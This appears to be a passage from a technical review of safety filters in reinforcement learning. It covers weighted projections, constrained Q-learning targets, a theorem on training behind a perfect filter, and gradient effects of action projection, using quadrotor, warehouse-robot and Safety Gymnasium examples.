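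Recent filters still use plain distance. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) draws 100 or 200 candidate actions, depending on the task, keeps those that are safe enough according to a learned safety value, and executes the one closest to the proposed action. *FAITH* (2026) is aimed at systems with many controls, where solving the projection at every step can take a lot of computation. It trains a neural network to output the correction directly, with an objective that rewards small changes and penalises unsafe ones.

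A filter that samples candidate actions could instead rank the safe ones by expected return, which takes one extra critic evaluation per candidate. This requires a critic for the task, which a controller supplied by someone else may not include, whereas plain projection needs only the controller's proposed action.

### Weighting the distance by curvature

Lin and Xu accept that maximising $Q$ inside the safe set is the right goal, but object that it may be too slow for real-time control. A learned $Q$ can have many peaks and valleys, so the search may require many restarts. They keep the projection and change its measure of distance:

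$$u_W = \arg\min_{v \in \mathbb{S}(x)} (v-u)^\top W(x)\,(v-u), \qquad W(x) = -\nabla_u^2 Q(x,u)$$

Here $u$ is the preferred action, and $W$ is the curvature of $Q$ at $u$ with the sign reversed, so that a peak has positive curvature. In the example, $W$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, so the weighted distance is $d_1^2 + 9d_2^2$. Minimising this distance is the same as maximising $Q$, and the filter executes (−0.8, 0.8).

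Plain projection is like growing a circle around the preferred action until it touches the safe set. The weighted version grows an ellipse whose shape matches the contours of $Q$. With linear safety limits, the weighted projection is still a quadratic program, about as fast to solve as the original. Even badly wrong weights can't make the filter unsafe, because the executed action still has to come from the same safe set.

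If $Q$ is exactly quadratic in the action, as here, the weighted projection finds the exact maximum of $Q$ in the safe set. Otherwise Lin and Xu bound the difference:

$$Q(x,u^*) - Q(x,u_W) \le \frac{L_2 D^3}{3\mu^3}$$

where $u^*$ is the safe action with the highest $Q$. The constant $L_2$ limits how quickly the curvature changes from one action to another, and is zero for a quadratic. $D$ is a weighted distance from the preferred action within which all the actions under comparison lie. The curvature is at least $\mu^2$ in every direction throughout that region, so a small $\mu$ means a nearly flat direction.

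The proof replaces $Q$ by its second-order Taylor expansion around the preferred action. The error at distance $r$ is at most $L_2 r^3/6$, and every action in the region is within Euclidean distance $D/\mu$ of the preferred action. The proof compares two actions, so the error counts twice, which gives the bound.

Being close to the best action doesn't guarantee an improvement on plain projection. For that, Lin and Xu require

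$$c\,\delta^2 \ge \frac{L_2 D^3}{3\mu^3}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta^2 - 1}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the weighted distance from the preferred action to $u_W$, and $\beta$ is how many times further away the plain projection lies, in the same weighted distance. The left side is the advantage that the quadratic approximation predicts. In the example it comes to 3.2, the loss due to plain projection. With $D^2 = 10$ and a curvature that never drops below 1, the condition holds for $L_2$ up to about 0.3.

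Lin and Xu conclude from this that weighting helps most when safety forces a large correction. That is correct if $D$ is fixed, but $D$ only has to cover the actions being compared, so it can shrink with the correction. Moving the preferred action from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) divides the predicted advantage by four and the error bound by eight. By this measure, the guarantee is easier to obtain for small corrections than large ones.

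Errors in the learned curvature add another term to the bound, $G\sqrt{2\rho}\,D/\mu^2$, where $\rho$ is the size of the curvature error and $G$ is the steepest slope of $Q$ in the region. In the example, this term greatly overstates the added loss. For $\rho = 0.01$ it is about 4.2, more than the whole advantage of 3.2, yet changing the first weight from 1 to 1.01 raises the actual loss by less than 0.0001.

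To obtain a usable curvature, Lin and Xu fit $Q$ to recorded data with two extra penalties, one on low curvature and one on rapidly changing curvature. These push the learned $Q$ towards the shape that the theorems require. But the bound for a learned $Q$ relies on assumptions about the true $Q$, and the penalties don't affect whether those assumptions hold.

Lin and Xu tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path past an obstacle. The state had 13 variables, including position, speed and orientation, and the action was the thrust of the four rotors, each between 0 and 1. A predictive controller proposed an action every 0.1 seconds, planning 20 steps ahead. They fitted $Q$ with 60 polynomial features of the state and 20 other nonlinear functions, using a discount factor of 0.99. Both projections avoided the obstacle. The weighted projection kept $Q$ higher and stayed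 closer to the path near the obstacle, with a similar computing time per step.

This is encouraging but fairly thin evidence. Lin and Xu present the comparison as curves, without giving numbers for the improvement in tracking or in $Q$. They probably computed $Q$ with the same fitted function that supplied the weights, in which case $Q$ is not a fully independent test of the filter. The closer tracking doesn't depend on that function, so it is more convincing. The simulation also allowed the safety condition to be relaxed when necessary, so the strict guarantee did not apply.

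### Q has to count later limits too

So far the example has taken $Q$ as given, but the return that $Q$ estimates depends on which actions will be available later. If $Q$ is learned as though the safety constraint did not apply from the next step onwards, it will overestimate the return of any action that leads towards a forbidden shortcut.

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) give a small example of this in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*. An agent first chooses between an upper and a lower path. The lower path is safe and ends with a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a second choice between two branches. One passes through an unsafe state and ends with a reward of 3, and the other is safe and ends with a reward of 1. Ordinary Q-learning assigns the upper path a value of 3, so the agent takes it. If a safety check then blocks the unsafe branch, the agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it could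 have got on the lower path.

The filter worked correctly in this case, since the first action was already safe and the second was the best safe action available. Half of the shortfall of 2 is the loss from the constraint, because no safe policy can collect more than 2. The other half arises because $Q$ included reward from the unsafe branch, and no choice of distance would recover it.

The remedy is to restrict the maximum in the learning target to safe actions:

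$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{u' \in \mathbb{S}(x')} Q(x',u')$$

The upper path then has a value of 1, and the agent takes the lower one. Gros and colleagues require the same restriction. They note that SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, needs no change because it uses the value of the next executed action instead of the maximum, and every executed action is already safe.

The effect can be large in a more realistic task. Kalweit and colleagues trained agents to change lanes on a simulated motorway with 20 to 80 other vehicles. The agents had to drive close to a desired speed while obeying a safety rule, a keep-right rule and a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. All methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions. An agent that applied the rules only when choosing its action stayed in its initial lane in all ten training runs. An agent with the rules in its learning target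 was the only one to obey them at every step, and it also drove fast. Two of the three rules have little to do with safety, so the difference between these agents doesn't measure how much a safety filter alone would reduce performance.

The quadrotor's $Q$ did not have this restriction. Lin and Xu's definition of $Q$ and their learning target both take the maximum over all next actions, safe or unsafe. Their claim to recover the "long-term optimal safe action" for a quadratic $Q$ therefore needs the further assumption that $Q$ already reflects the limits on every later action. Without it, the filter finds the best safe action for a drone that will face no safety limits after this step.

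Adding the restriction may make $Q$ less smooth than their bound requires. In a linear system with quadratic rewards and linear limits, for example, the constrained $Q$ consists of quadratic pieces, and its curvature can jump where two pieces meet, which no finite $L_2$ allows.

Their bound also applies to one decision at a time. Suppose $Q$ is correct for the best policy inside the safe set, and the filter's choice in each state falls short of the highest safe $Q$ by at most $C$. The gap in return is then the discounted sum of these shortfalls along the path that the system actually takes:

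$$J(\pi^*_C) - J(\pi_\infty) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left(Q(x_k,u_k^*) - Q(x_k,u_k)\right)\right] \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $u_k$ is the executed action and $u_k^*$ is the best safe one. At the quadrotor's discount factor of 0.99, the loss in return can be up to 100 times the loss per step. This worst case occurs when the filter falls short by the full $C$ at every step forever. If the filter interferes only during the first second of flight, which is ten steps, the factor is 9.6. The loss in return can therefore depend as much on how often the preferred action is unsafe as on how badly the filter corrects it.

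### Learning only from safe actions

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids projection. It starts from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, a randomised controller that is assumed to stay within the safe states. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the learner to compare them. Engineers can build one from an existing controller or fit one to recordings that contain no unsafe states.

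The learner estimates $Q$ from this experience alone. The danger is again that it overrates actions it has never seen, so the learning target includes a penalty for departing from $\pi_b$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a finite number of actions, the target works out as

$$r + \gamma \lambda \ln \sum_{u'} \pi_b(u'|x')\, e^{Q(x',u')/\lambda}$$

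The final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\pi_b(u|x)\,e^{Q(x,u)/\lambda}$. Suppose two safe actions have values 1 and 2, and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the behaviour policy chooses each half of the time, the final policy takes the better one 88% of the time. If the behaviour policy takes the better action only 1% of the time, the final policy takes it just 7% of the time. A smaller $\lambda$ would raise both figures but also make the learner rely more on estimates for rare actions.

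The method therefore loses no performance from projecting, but the penalty can reduce performance. If the behaviour policy never takes some safe actions, the penalty has much the same effect as a safe set that is too small.

Lim and colleagues tested the method with five random seeds on two standard toy problems. In the first, an agent must cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The learned policy did better than the behaviour policy that supplied its data, and training was faster and steadier than with ordinary Q-learning on the same data. In the second, the agent must balance a pole on a cart, and they counted tilts beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. With two discrete actions, the method reached the best possible performance, while most competing methods failed or were unstable.

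It did less well with continuous forces and a behaviour policy fitted to recorded data. The result was overly cautious and had low returns, and some competitors did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy.

The safety guarantee is also weaker than you would expect from the method's name. To keep the divergence finite, the algorithm replaces $\pi_b$ in both formulas with a version that gives every action a small probability, including unsafe ones. Data collection is unaffected because it uses the original $\pi_b$. But the final policy can choose an unsafe action, and is more likely to if $Q$ overestimates that action's value, because the action's probability depends exponentially on $Q$. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they allow a small probability of visiting unsafe states, so a system that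 must never enter one would still need a filter.

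## Can a learner trained behind a safety filter still reach the best safe policy?

In the example with two controls, the learner proposed (1, 1) because it evaluated each action as if the machine would execute it. Suppose instead that the filter runs during training. When the learner proposes (1, 1), the machine executes (0, 0) and the learner receives a loss of 5. When it proposes (−0.8, 0.8), the filter leaves the action unchanged and the loss is 1.8. A learner that tries both will come to favor the second, which is the best safe action. This removes the extra loss of 3.2, even though the filter still uses plain distance.

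Oh and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with many steps and almost any kind of filter. Their assumptions are strong, and some rarely hold on real machines.

### The theorem

The starting point is an ordinary decision process with states, actions, rewards and random transitions, to which Oh and colleagues add a set $\mathcal{F}$ of failure states. They call the result a safety-critical Markov decision process. The problem is to find

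$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left[x_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\right] = 1$$

Let $\Omega^*$ again be the largest controlled-invariant set without failure states, and let $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$ contain the actions that keep every possible next state in $\Omega^*$. A policy that only uses these actions stays safe forever. Conversely, a policy that can leave $\Omega^*$ has some chance of failing. If it had none, the states from which it is certain to avoid failure would form an invariant set, since the policy could only move from one such state to another. Adding them to $\Omega^*$ would give a larger invariant set, which is impossible because $\Omega^*$ is the largest. So the safe policies are exactly those that choose from $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$ in every state of $\Omega^*$.

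A perfect filter is a function $\phi$ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. It has to meet two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

- $\phi(x,u)$ lies in $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$ for every proposal $u$.
- $\phi(x,u) = u$ whenever $u$ is already in $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$.

The first condition makes the filter safe, and the second makes it as permissive as a safe filter can be. Neither determines which safe action should replace an unsafe one.

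Putting the filter into the environment creates a new decision process, in which a proposal has the reward and the consequences of the action that the filter lets through:

$$r_\phi(x,u) = r(x, \phi(x,u)), \qquad P_\phi(\cdot \mid x,u) = P(\cdot \mid x, \phi(x,u))$$

The learner needs no model of the filter and treats this process like any other environment.

The theorem has three parts. First, the system never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, however bad the current policy is. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process. Third, if the learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy the machine executes is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy from every starting state in $\Omega^*$.

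For this to hold, a perfect filter must exist, $\Omega^*$ must not be empty, and every training episode must start inside $\Omega^*$. The rewards must be bounded, and the system, rewards and filter must not change over time. The technical conditions are that $\Omega^*$ is closed and that the functions involved are regular enough for the expected values to be well defined.

### Why the best return stays the same

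Let $V(x)$ be the highest return obtainable from state $x$ in the filtered environment. It satisfies

$$V(x) = \max_{u} \left\{ r(x,\phi(x,u)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right] \right\}$$

where $x'$ is the next state after the machine executes $\phi(x,u)$. For the best safe policy, the equation is the same except that the maximum runs directly over the safe actions:

$$V(x) = \max_{v \in \mathbb{S}^*(x)} \left\{ r(x,v) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right] \right\}$$

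The filter's first condition keeps $\phi(x,u)$ inside $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$, and its second ensures that every member of $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$ equals $\phi(x,u)$ for some proposal $u$. Both maxima are therefore over the same options, so the two equations are equivalent.

That equation has only one bounded solution. If the largest difference between two bounded solutions in any state were $\delta$, substituting them into the right-hand side would give results that differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Those results are the same two solutions, so $\delta \le \gamma\delta$, and $\delta$ must be zero. The best return behind the filter therefore equals the best safe return.

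The $\varepsilon$ carries over because the learner's return in the filtered environment is the machine's return. If training stops 0.1 short of the best filtered return, the machine's return is also 0.1 below that of the best safe policy.

This argument doesn't require the filter to choose the nearest safe action. In the two-control example, a filter could replace every unsafe proposal with (−5, 5), which is safe but has a loss of 90, and the learner's best option would still be to propose (−0.8, 0.8). A fully trained learner can avoid replacements with high loss, whereas the performance of a controller that can't adapt depends heavily on which replacement the filter picks. The choice still matters during training, because poor replacements increase the loss during exploration.

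An exact projection onto $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$ is a perfect filter, as *FAITH* points out, but a projection onto a convex approximation inside $\mathbb{S}^*(x)$ generally isn't, because it changes some actions that were already safe.

### Why projection hurts Q-learning but not this learner

The theorem is compatible with the result of Gros and colleagues, who showed that projecting the action with the highest $Q$ generally misses the best safe action, because the two results are about different learners. In the Q-learning case, the critic estimates the value of executing each action, and the projection comes after the choice. Behind a filter, the critic learns the value of proposing an action, $Q_\phi(x,u) = Q(x,\phi(x,u))$, so the value that the learner maximises already includes the effect of the projection.

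| Proposed action | Loss if executed as proposed | Action after projection | Loss after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 5 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| (−0.8, 0.8) | 1.8 | (−0.8, 0.8) | 1.8 |
| (0.2, 1.8) | 3.2 | (−0.8, 0.8) | 1.8 |

A learner that chooses by the second column proposes (1, 1) and gets a loss of 5, while one that chooses by the last column gets a loss of 1.8.

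Training with the filter also makes the learned values reflect the limits on later actions. In the two-path example of Kalweit and colleagues, when the agent proposes the unsafe branch, the filter sends it down the safe one, and it receives a reward of 1 instead of 3. The upper path is then worth 1, so the agent takes the lower path, which is worth 2.

All this depends on which action the learner stores in its memory. The learner of Oh and colleagues stores the proposed action, together with the reward and next state that followed. If an engineer stores the executed action instead, which might seem more accurate, the critic is trained only on safe actions and has to extrapolate to the others. If the policy still searches all actions for the one with the highest estimated value, it can again choose unsafe actions whose value the critic overestimates, and the projection again has to correct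 a choice made without taking it into account.

Oh and colleagues describe the policy as trained "entirely agnostic to the safety filter". This means the algorithm needs no special term or model for the filter. It doesn't mean one can train the policy first and add the filter later.

The filter also has to stay on after training, as the last row of the table shows. While the filter is running, (0.2, 1.8) is exactly as good a proposal as (−0.8, 0.8), so the learner has no reason to avoid (0.2, 1.8), which is unsafe without the filter.

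In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested a simulated quadrotor with the projection used only during training and with it added only afterwards. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay half a metre above a ceiling it was not allowed to cross. When they removed the projection after training, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. When they trained without it and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45% larger than with the projection in place throughout. Their learner differentiates through the projection, which Markgraf and colleagues call safeguarding the policy rather than the environment. The best attainable return is the same whether the policy or the environment is safeguarded.

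### When the filter's safe set is too small

A warehouse robot has to reach a charging dock, and docking earns a reward of 10. The direct route takes one step but crosses a weak floor that might collapse. A narrow gap between two shelves is safe and takes three steps. A detour around the shelves takes six. With a discount factor of 0.9 and docking on the step after arrival, the three routes are worth

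$$10 \cdot 0.9^1 = 9, \qquad 10 \cdot 0.9^3 = 7.29, \qquad 10 \cdot 0.9^6 \approx 5.31$$

With a perfect filter, the learner can reach 7.29, which is 1.71 less than the direct route yields. This loss comes from the constraint, and the theorem does not change it.

Now suppose the engineers can't verify that the robot fits through the gap, so their filter blocks it. The filter still uses a controlled-invariant set $\Omega$, but this set is smaller than $\Omega^*$. The same proof holds with $\Omega$ in place of $\Omega^*$, but its conclusion is weaker because the executable policies are now only those that stay in $\Omega$. The best of them is worth 5.31, so a learner that converges to it is still 1.98 below the best safe policy.

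Yun and colleagues state a theorem that their learner can reach the best policy its safety certificate covers. This is the best safe policy overall if the certificate covers an optimal safe policy. So the filter doesn't always need the largest safe set. If it blocked a different gap, off the three-step route, the robot would lose no performance.

Experiments by Yun and colleagues show that the size of the safe set can greatly affect performance. Their method counts a state as safe if a backup policy can bring the vehicle from there into a small verified region within a fixed time. In a lane-keeping task, they compared a backup policy designed by hand with one trained to reach the region quickly. The trained policy made the safe set about 43% larger, and the final learner's typical sideways error fell from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. Neither version had any violations in 10,000 test episodes.

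The constraint causes part of the remaining error. The path swung 2.5 m to each side, but the vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly up to the limit, then drove along the limit until the path came back, would still have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 m. The larger set therefore removed a good deal of the avoidable error. The speed-tracking error rose from 0.43 to 0.80 m/s. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which put more weight on sideways position.

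### What the other assumptions rule out

The set $\Omega^*$ can be empty. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, as in many simulations, a large enough one might push the system into failure from any state. No action is then certain to be safe, and the theorem gives no guarantee unless engineers assume a maximum disturbance.

The filter must also stay fixed, which excludes methods that improve it while the policy is learning. Each change to the filter changes the environment, and possibly the best policy too. *FAITH* keeps training its filter and freezes it only during each policy update. One of its experiments suggests that these changes did little harm. On a circle-driving task, a new policy trained behind the finished, fixed filter had an average return of 18.46, against 19.20 when the policy and filter learned together. That difference is small compared with the variation between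 runs.

The weakest claim is that an algorithm that converges without a filter will also converge behind one. The filter therefore preserves any convergence guarantee the algorithm already had, but many algorithms in use have none. Oh and colleagues say the result covers tabular Q-learning, a type of actor-critic method and soft policy iteration, provided that the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and the learner continues to explore enough. Their experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC), which replaces the tables of soft policy iteration with neural networks, and the convergence proof for tables does not extend to those networks. SAC also receives a bonus for varying its actions, so even an ideal version would optimize something slightly different from return.

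A learner can also converge to a policy that isn't the best safe one, because many actor-critic methods are only guaranteed to approach a policy that small changes don't improve. Suppose the warehouse robot has a perfect filter but settles on the detour because it rarely found its way through the gap during exploration. The third claim of the theorem still holds, with $\varepsilon = 1.98$. The return is 5.31, the same as with the overcautious filter, but better exploration could help this robot, while the other one needs a larger safe set. In the accounting used so far, this shortfall counts as part of the loss from the projection, although an unfiltered learner might have got stuck in the same way.

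The theorem also assumes a single learner in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend it to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever the opponent does. If two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own policy, then the policies executed after filtering are an equilibrium among all safe policies. The reasoning is much the same as before. The filter would leave any safe change of policy unaltered, so the player could already have made that change in the filtered game.

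Wu and colleagues tested their method in a simulated game in which two four-legged robots tried to reach each other's end of a small field. Their method had the highest win rate of the nine tested. But the proof only compares policies against opponents that also stay safe. A reckless opponent might charge at the robot, knowing that the filter will make the robot back away. The two would not collide, so the opponent would not be penalised for the risk it took.

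### The experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. The learner drove a small car by setting the torque on each of two wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed target in a walled square with four pillars, with a reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall was a violation. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle, close to a wall it was not allowed to cross.

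The car's sensors returned 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute the largest safe set on a grid. Instead, Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a safety policy, which tries only to avoid violations, and a network that estimates how safe each state is. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter looks up the estimated safety and hands control to the safety policy if the estimate is too low.
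- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy. If the car comes safely to a stop within that time, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

A parked car stays safe, so a poor safety policy makes the rollout-based filter more restrictive but doesn't make it invalid.

The comparison included SAC without a filter and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Episodes of unfiltered SAC ended at the first violation. Each method had five runs, with 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The table describes the returns in words because Oh and colleagues show them as curves.

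| Method | Violations in training: Goal | Violations in training: Circle | Return: Goal | Return: Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none | none | about the same as unfiltered SAC | highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | fewer than SAC or CPO | fewer than SAC or CPO | about the same as unfiltered SAC | about the same as unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, no filter | second most | most | level with both filtered learners | well below the rollout-based filter |
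| CPO | most | second most | much lower | very little |

With longer training, CPO caught up with the others on Goal. On Circle, it matched unfiltered SAC but stayed below the learner with the rollout-based filter.

A filtered learner beat an unfiltered one on Circle because the unfiltered learner stopped improving too early. The unfiltered car could have driven exactly as the filtered one did, for the same reward, so its best possible return is at least as high. Oh and colleagues think the filter helped by removing unsafe exploration, since driving fast near a wall leads to many crashes in early training. This is plausible, and the learner with the rollout-based filter also learned faster. But they treat a levelled-off curve as a sign of convergence, and the unfiltered learner's curve levelled off below its best possible return. The filtered learners' returns may also be some way below the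 best safe return.

The experiments also don't quite match the theorem. The value-based filter let some violations through. The rollout-based filter blocks any action after which the safety policy fails to stop the car within 100 steps, even if some other manoeuvre would have kept the car safe. Both filters hand control to a separate safety policy instead of projecting the action onto a safe set. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations, so its results are probably somewhat better than they would be on a new task.

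The violation counts also exclude violations during the safety policy's training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times the budget of the Goal task. That much training is practical in a simulator, and engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same car and obstacles. On a real car with no good simulator, many of the learner's crashes would happen before the filter existed.

Imperfect filters did not lower the return on two tasks where the car can always stop and the unfiltered learner also had an incentive to avoid violations. These results do not measure the loss from the projection, because nobody knows the best safe return on either task.

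*FAITH* includes a test where the best safe return is known. The learner controls the acceleration of a point mass on a line. Safe positions lie between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so the best safe policy brings the mass as close to a limit as possible without crossing it. The table shows the average returns.

| Controller | Return |
|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.37 |
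| Learner trained behind an exact filter | −219.40 |
| Learner trained behind a learned filter | −220.64 |
| Learned filter, policy not trained through it | −230.45 |

With the exact filter, the learner came within 0.03 of the optimum, which strongly supports the theorem. With the learned filter, the gap was 1.27. When the policy did not train through the filter, the gap rose to 11.08. The policy may not account for all of that gap, because the filter was learning from that policy's data and was worse as a result, with violations in about 2.5% of episodes that could have been safe.

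The system has only two state variables and one control, so one shouldn't expect gaps this small on a humanoid robot. The experiment does show that the theorem has little to do with the return lost to the constraint itself. Another controller in the same experiment exceeded the limit in every episode and had a return of −187.46, so staying safe lowers the return by at least 32 here, even with a perfect filter and a perfect learner.

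## What does the projection do to the gradients the learner follows?

Even if the best safe return is attainable with a filter in place, most learners have to reach it by small steps from the current proposal, each in the direction that increases the return, and a projection can keep them from finding that direction.

Suppose an action is safe if $u_1 \le 0$, and

$$Q = -(u_1 + 0.5)^2 - u_2^2$$

The best action, (−0.5, 0), is safe, so the constraint causes no loss. The policy currently proposes (1, 0.5), and the machine executes (0, 0.5), for a value of −0.5. Reducing $u_2$ slightly would improve the executed action, but reducing $u_1$ slightly would change nothing, because the machine would still execute 0 for that component. The learner therefore brings $u_2$ down to 0, never corrects $u_1$, and stops at the proposal (1, 0). The machine then executes (0, 0), whose value is 0.25 lower than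 that of the best safe action, and the projection causes all of this loss.

A learner that stored the projected action would avoid the problem. In the earlier example with two controls, it would continue from (0, 0.5), where $Q$ rises as $u_1$ decreases, and end at (−0.5, 0). But a neural network can't store a corrected action for a single state. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that projecting the weights instead, so that the network's actions are safe in every state, is not trivial in general.

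### The corrected gradient

Gros and colleagues work out how the executed action responds when the proposal changes a little. Let $u$ be the proposal, $v$ the closest safe action, and $s(v) = 0$ the active constraints, meaning those that stop $v$ from moving closer to $u$. At the closest point,

$$v - u + \nabla s(v)\,\mu = 0, \qquad s(v) = 0$$

where each entry of $\mu$ measures how hard one constraint pushes the action back. Now shift the proposal by a small amount $du$. The other quantities shift too, and both equations must still hold:

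$$H\,dv + \nabla s\,d\mu = du, \qquad \nabla s^\top dv = 0$$

The matrix $H$ is the identity plus a term for the curvature of the boundary. By the second equation, $v$ can only slide along the boundary. So we can write $dv = \mathcal{N} n$, where the columns of $\mathcal{N}$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary and $n$ holds the distances moved. Multiplying the first equation by $\mathcal{N}^\top$ removes $d\mu$, because the columns of $\mathcal{N}$ are perpendicular to $\nabla s$. Solving for $n$ gives

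$$dv = M\,du, \qquad M = \mathcal{N}\left(\mathcal{N}^\top H \mathcal{N}\right)^{-1}\mathcal{N}^\top$$

The policy gradient for a deterministic policy that ends in a projection is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, M(x)\, \nabla_u Q(x, u^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

where the slope of $Q$ is taken at the executed action. If the proposal is safe, $M$ is the identity and the formula is the ordinary one. If it is unsafe, $M$ removes every component of the slope that is perpendicular to an active constraint. In the example, the slope of $Q$ at (0, 0.5) is (−1, −1), and $M$ turns it into (0, −1). In a corner where the active constraints block every direction, $M$ is zero and the learner gets no information from that state at all.

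A curved boundary also shrinks the gradient components that run along it. The car's tyres can deliver 5 m/s² in any horizontal direction. If the policy proposes 10 m/s², changing the proposal's direction moves the executed action only half as far as it moves the proposal, so $M$ halves the gradient along the boundary. At 50 m/s², $M$ would reduce it to a tenth.

The derivation requires that no active constraint is redundant and that the closest point is a strict minimum. It does not hold for proposals exactly on the boundary, which Gros and colleagues disregard because these have probability zero. The effect is still present in current methods. *SAFTER* (2026), for example, projects onto a half-space, which removes the perpendicular component from its policy's gradient in the same way.

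### Leaving the correction out

An engineer who ignores the projection when computing the gradient leaves out $M$. In the example, this would help, because following the full slope of (−1, −1) would also lower $u_1$, and after enough steps the proposal would cross into the safe set and settle at the best action.

Shared weights cause the trouble. For example, a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ might propose $u = \theta$ in two equally common states. In state A, actions must satisfy $u \le 0$, and $Q = -(u-2)^2$. In state B there is no limit, and $Q = -(u-1)^2$. The best choice is $\theta = 1$, because the machine then executes 0 in state A, the best safe action there, and 1 in state B. If the gradient includes $M$, state A contributes nothing to it when $\theta$ is positive, and state B brings $\theta$ to 1.

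Without $M$, state A contributes a slope of 4 however large $\theta$ becomes, because the executed action stays at 0. The slopes from the two states cancel only at $\theta = 3$, where the loss in state B is 4. Gros and colleagues warn about this bias and recommend always computing $M$.

The two examples are consistent because an unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee that the learner reaches the best safe policy. The gradient with $M$ is the true slope of the return, but that slope is zero at (1, 0), even though a much better action exists some distance away.

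### Random proposals

A stochastic policy draws its proposals at random, and the filter projects each draw. Suppose the policy in the first example draws $u_1$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. About 97.7% of the draws are positive, and the projection moves all of them to exactly 0. The executed actions therefore have a spike of probability on the boundary, where their density is infinite. This complicates the usual update for stochastic policies, which needs the score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u|x)$, the gradient of a log density.

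Gros and colleagues show that the learner can take the score at the proposed action and the advantage $A$ at the executed one:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u|x)\, A(x, u^{\text{safe}})\right]$$

This gradient is unbiased and needs no matrix $M$. Intuitively, $\theta$ affects only how the proposal is drawn, and the projection is a fixed rule applied afterwards. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that never sends two proposals to the same action. The density of the executed actions is then the density of the proposals times a factor that doesn't depend on $\theta$, so both have the same score. Letting the approximation converge to the exact projection gives the formula.

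An unbiased gradient can still be weak. In the example, the gradient for the mean of $u_1$ is −0.014, against −3 without a filter. Its sign is right because 2.3% of the draws fall inside the safe set, where the value depends on $u_1$. But the learner has to detect, from noisy samples, a slope about 200 times smaller than the unfiltered one. With a standard deviation of 0.25, only about three draws in 100,000 would be safe, and in practice the learner would be as stuck as the deterministic one.

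### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) compare two designs to see which one this affects more. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The critic learns the value of proposing an action, and the policy follows the critic's gradient at that action. In the second, the filter is part of the policy. The critic learns the value of executing an action, and the learner differentiates through the projection, which brings $M$ into the gradient. Every executable policy in one design has a counterpart in the other, so the best attainable return is the same.

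Some stochastic methods also learn in exactly the same way whether the engineer counts the filter as part of the policy or of the environment. In advantage actor-critic (A2C), the critic estimates only the value of states, and the method computes the advantage from that estimate and the rewards received. Neither depends on how the engineer classifies the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting weights, every update is identical in both cases.

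Deterministic methods whose critic takes an action as input do differ, and action aliasing matters for them. The proposals that share an executed action lie on a line running outwards from the boundary and perpendicular to it or, behind a corner, fill a wedge. A perfect critic of proposals is therefore flat along these lines. In the example, its value at any $u_1 \ge 0$ is $-0.25 - u_2^2$, and its slope at (1, 0.5) is (0, −1). $M$ produces the same slope, so with perfect critics the two designs would follow the same gradient.

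A real critic is a neural network fitted to samples, so it reproduces the plateau only approximately. Near $u_1 = 0$, where the plateau meets the slope inside the safe set, the network's smooth curve continues some of that slope past the limit. This error can push a proposal back towards the safe set. The same correction doesn't occur when the filter is in the policy, because the solver computes $M$ exactly and the perpendicular component is always zero. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that aliasing should do more harm in that design.

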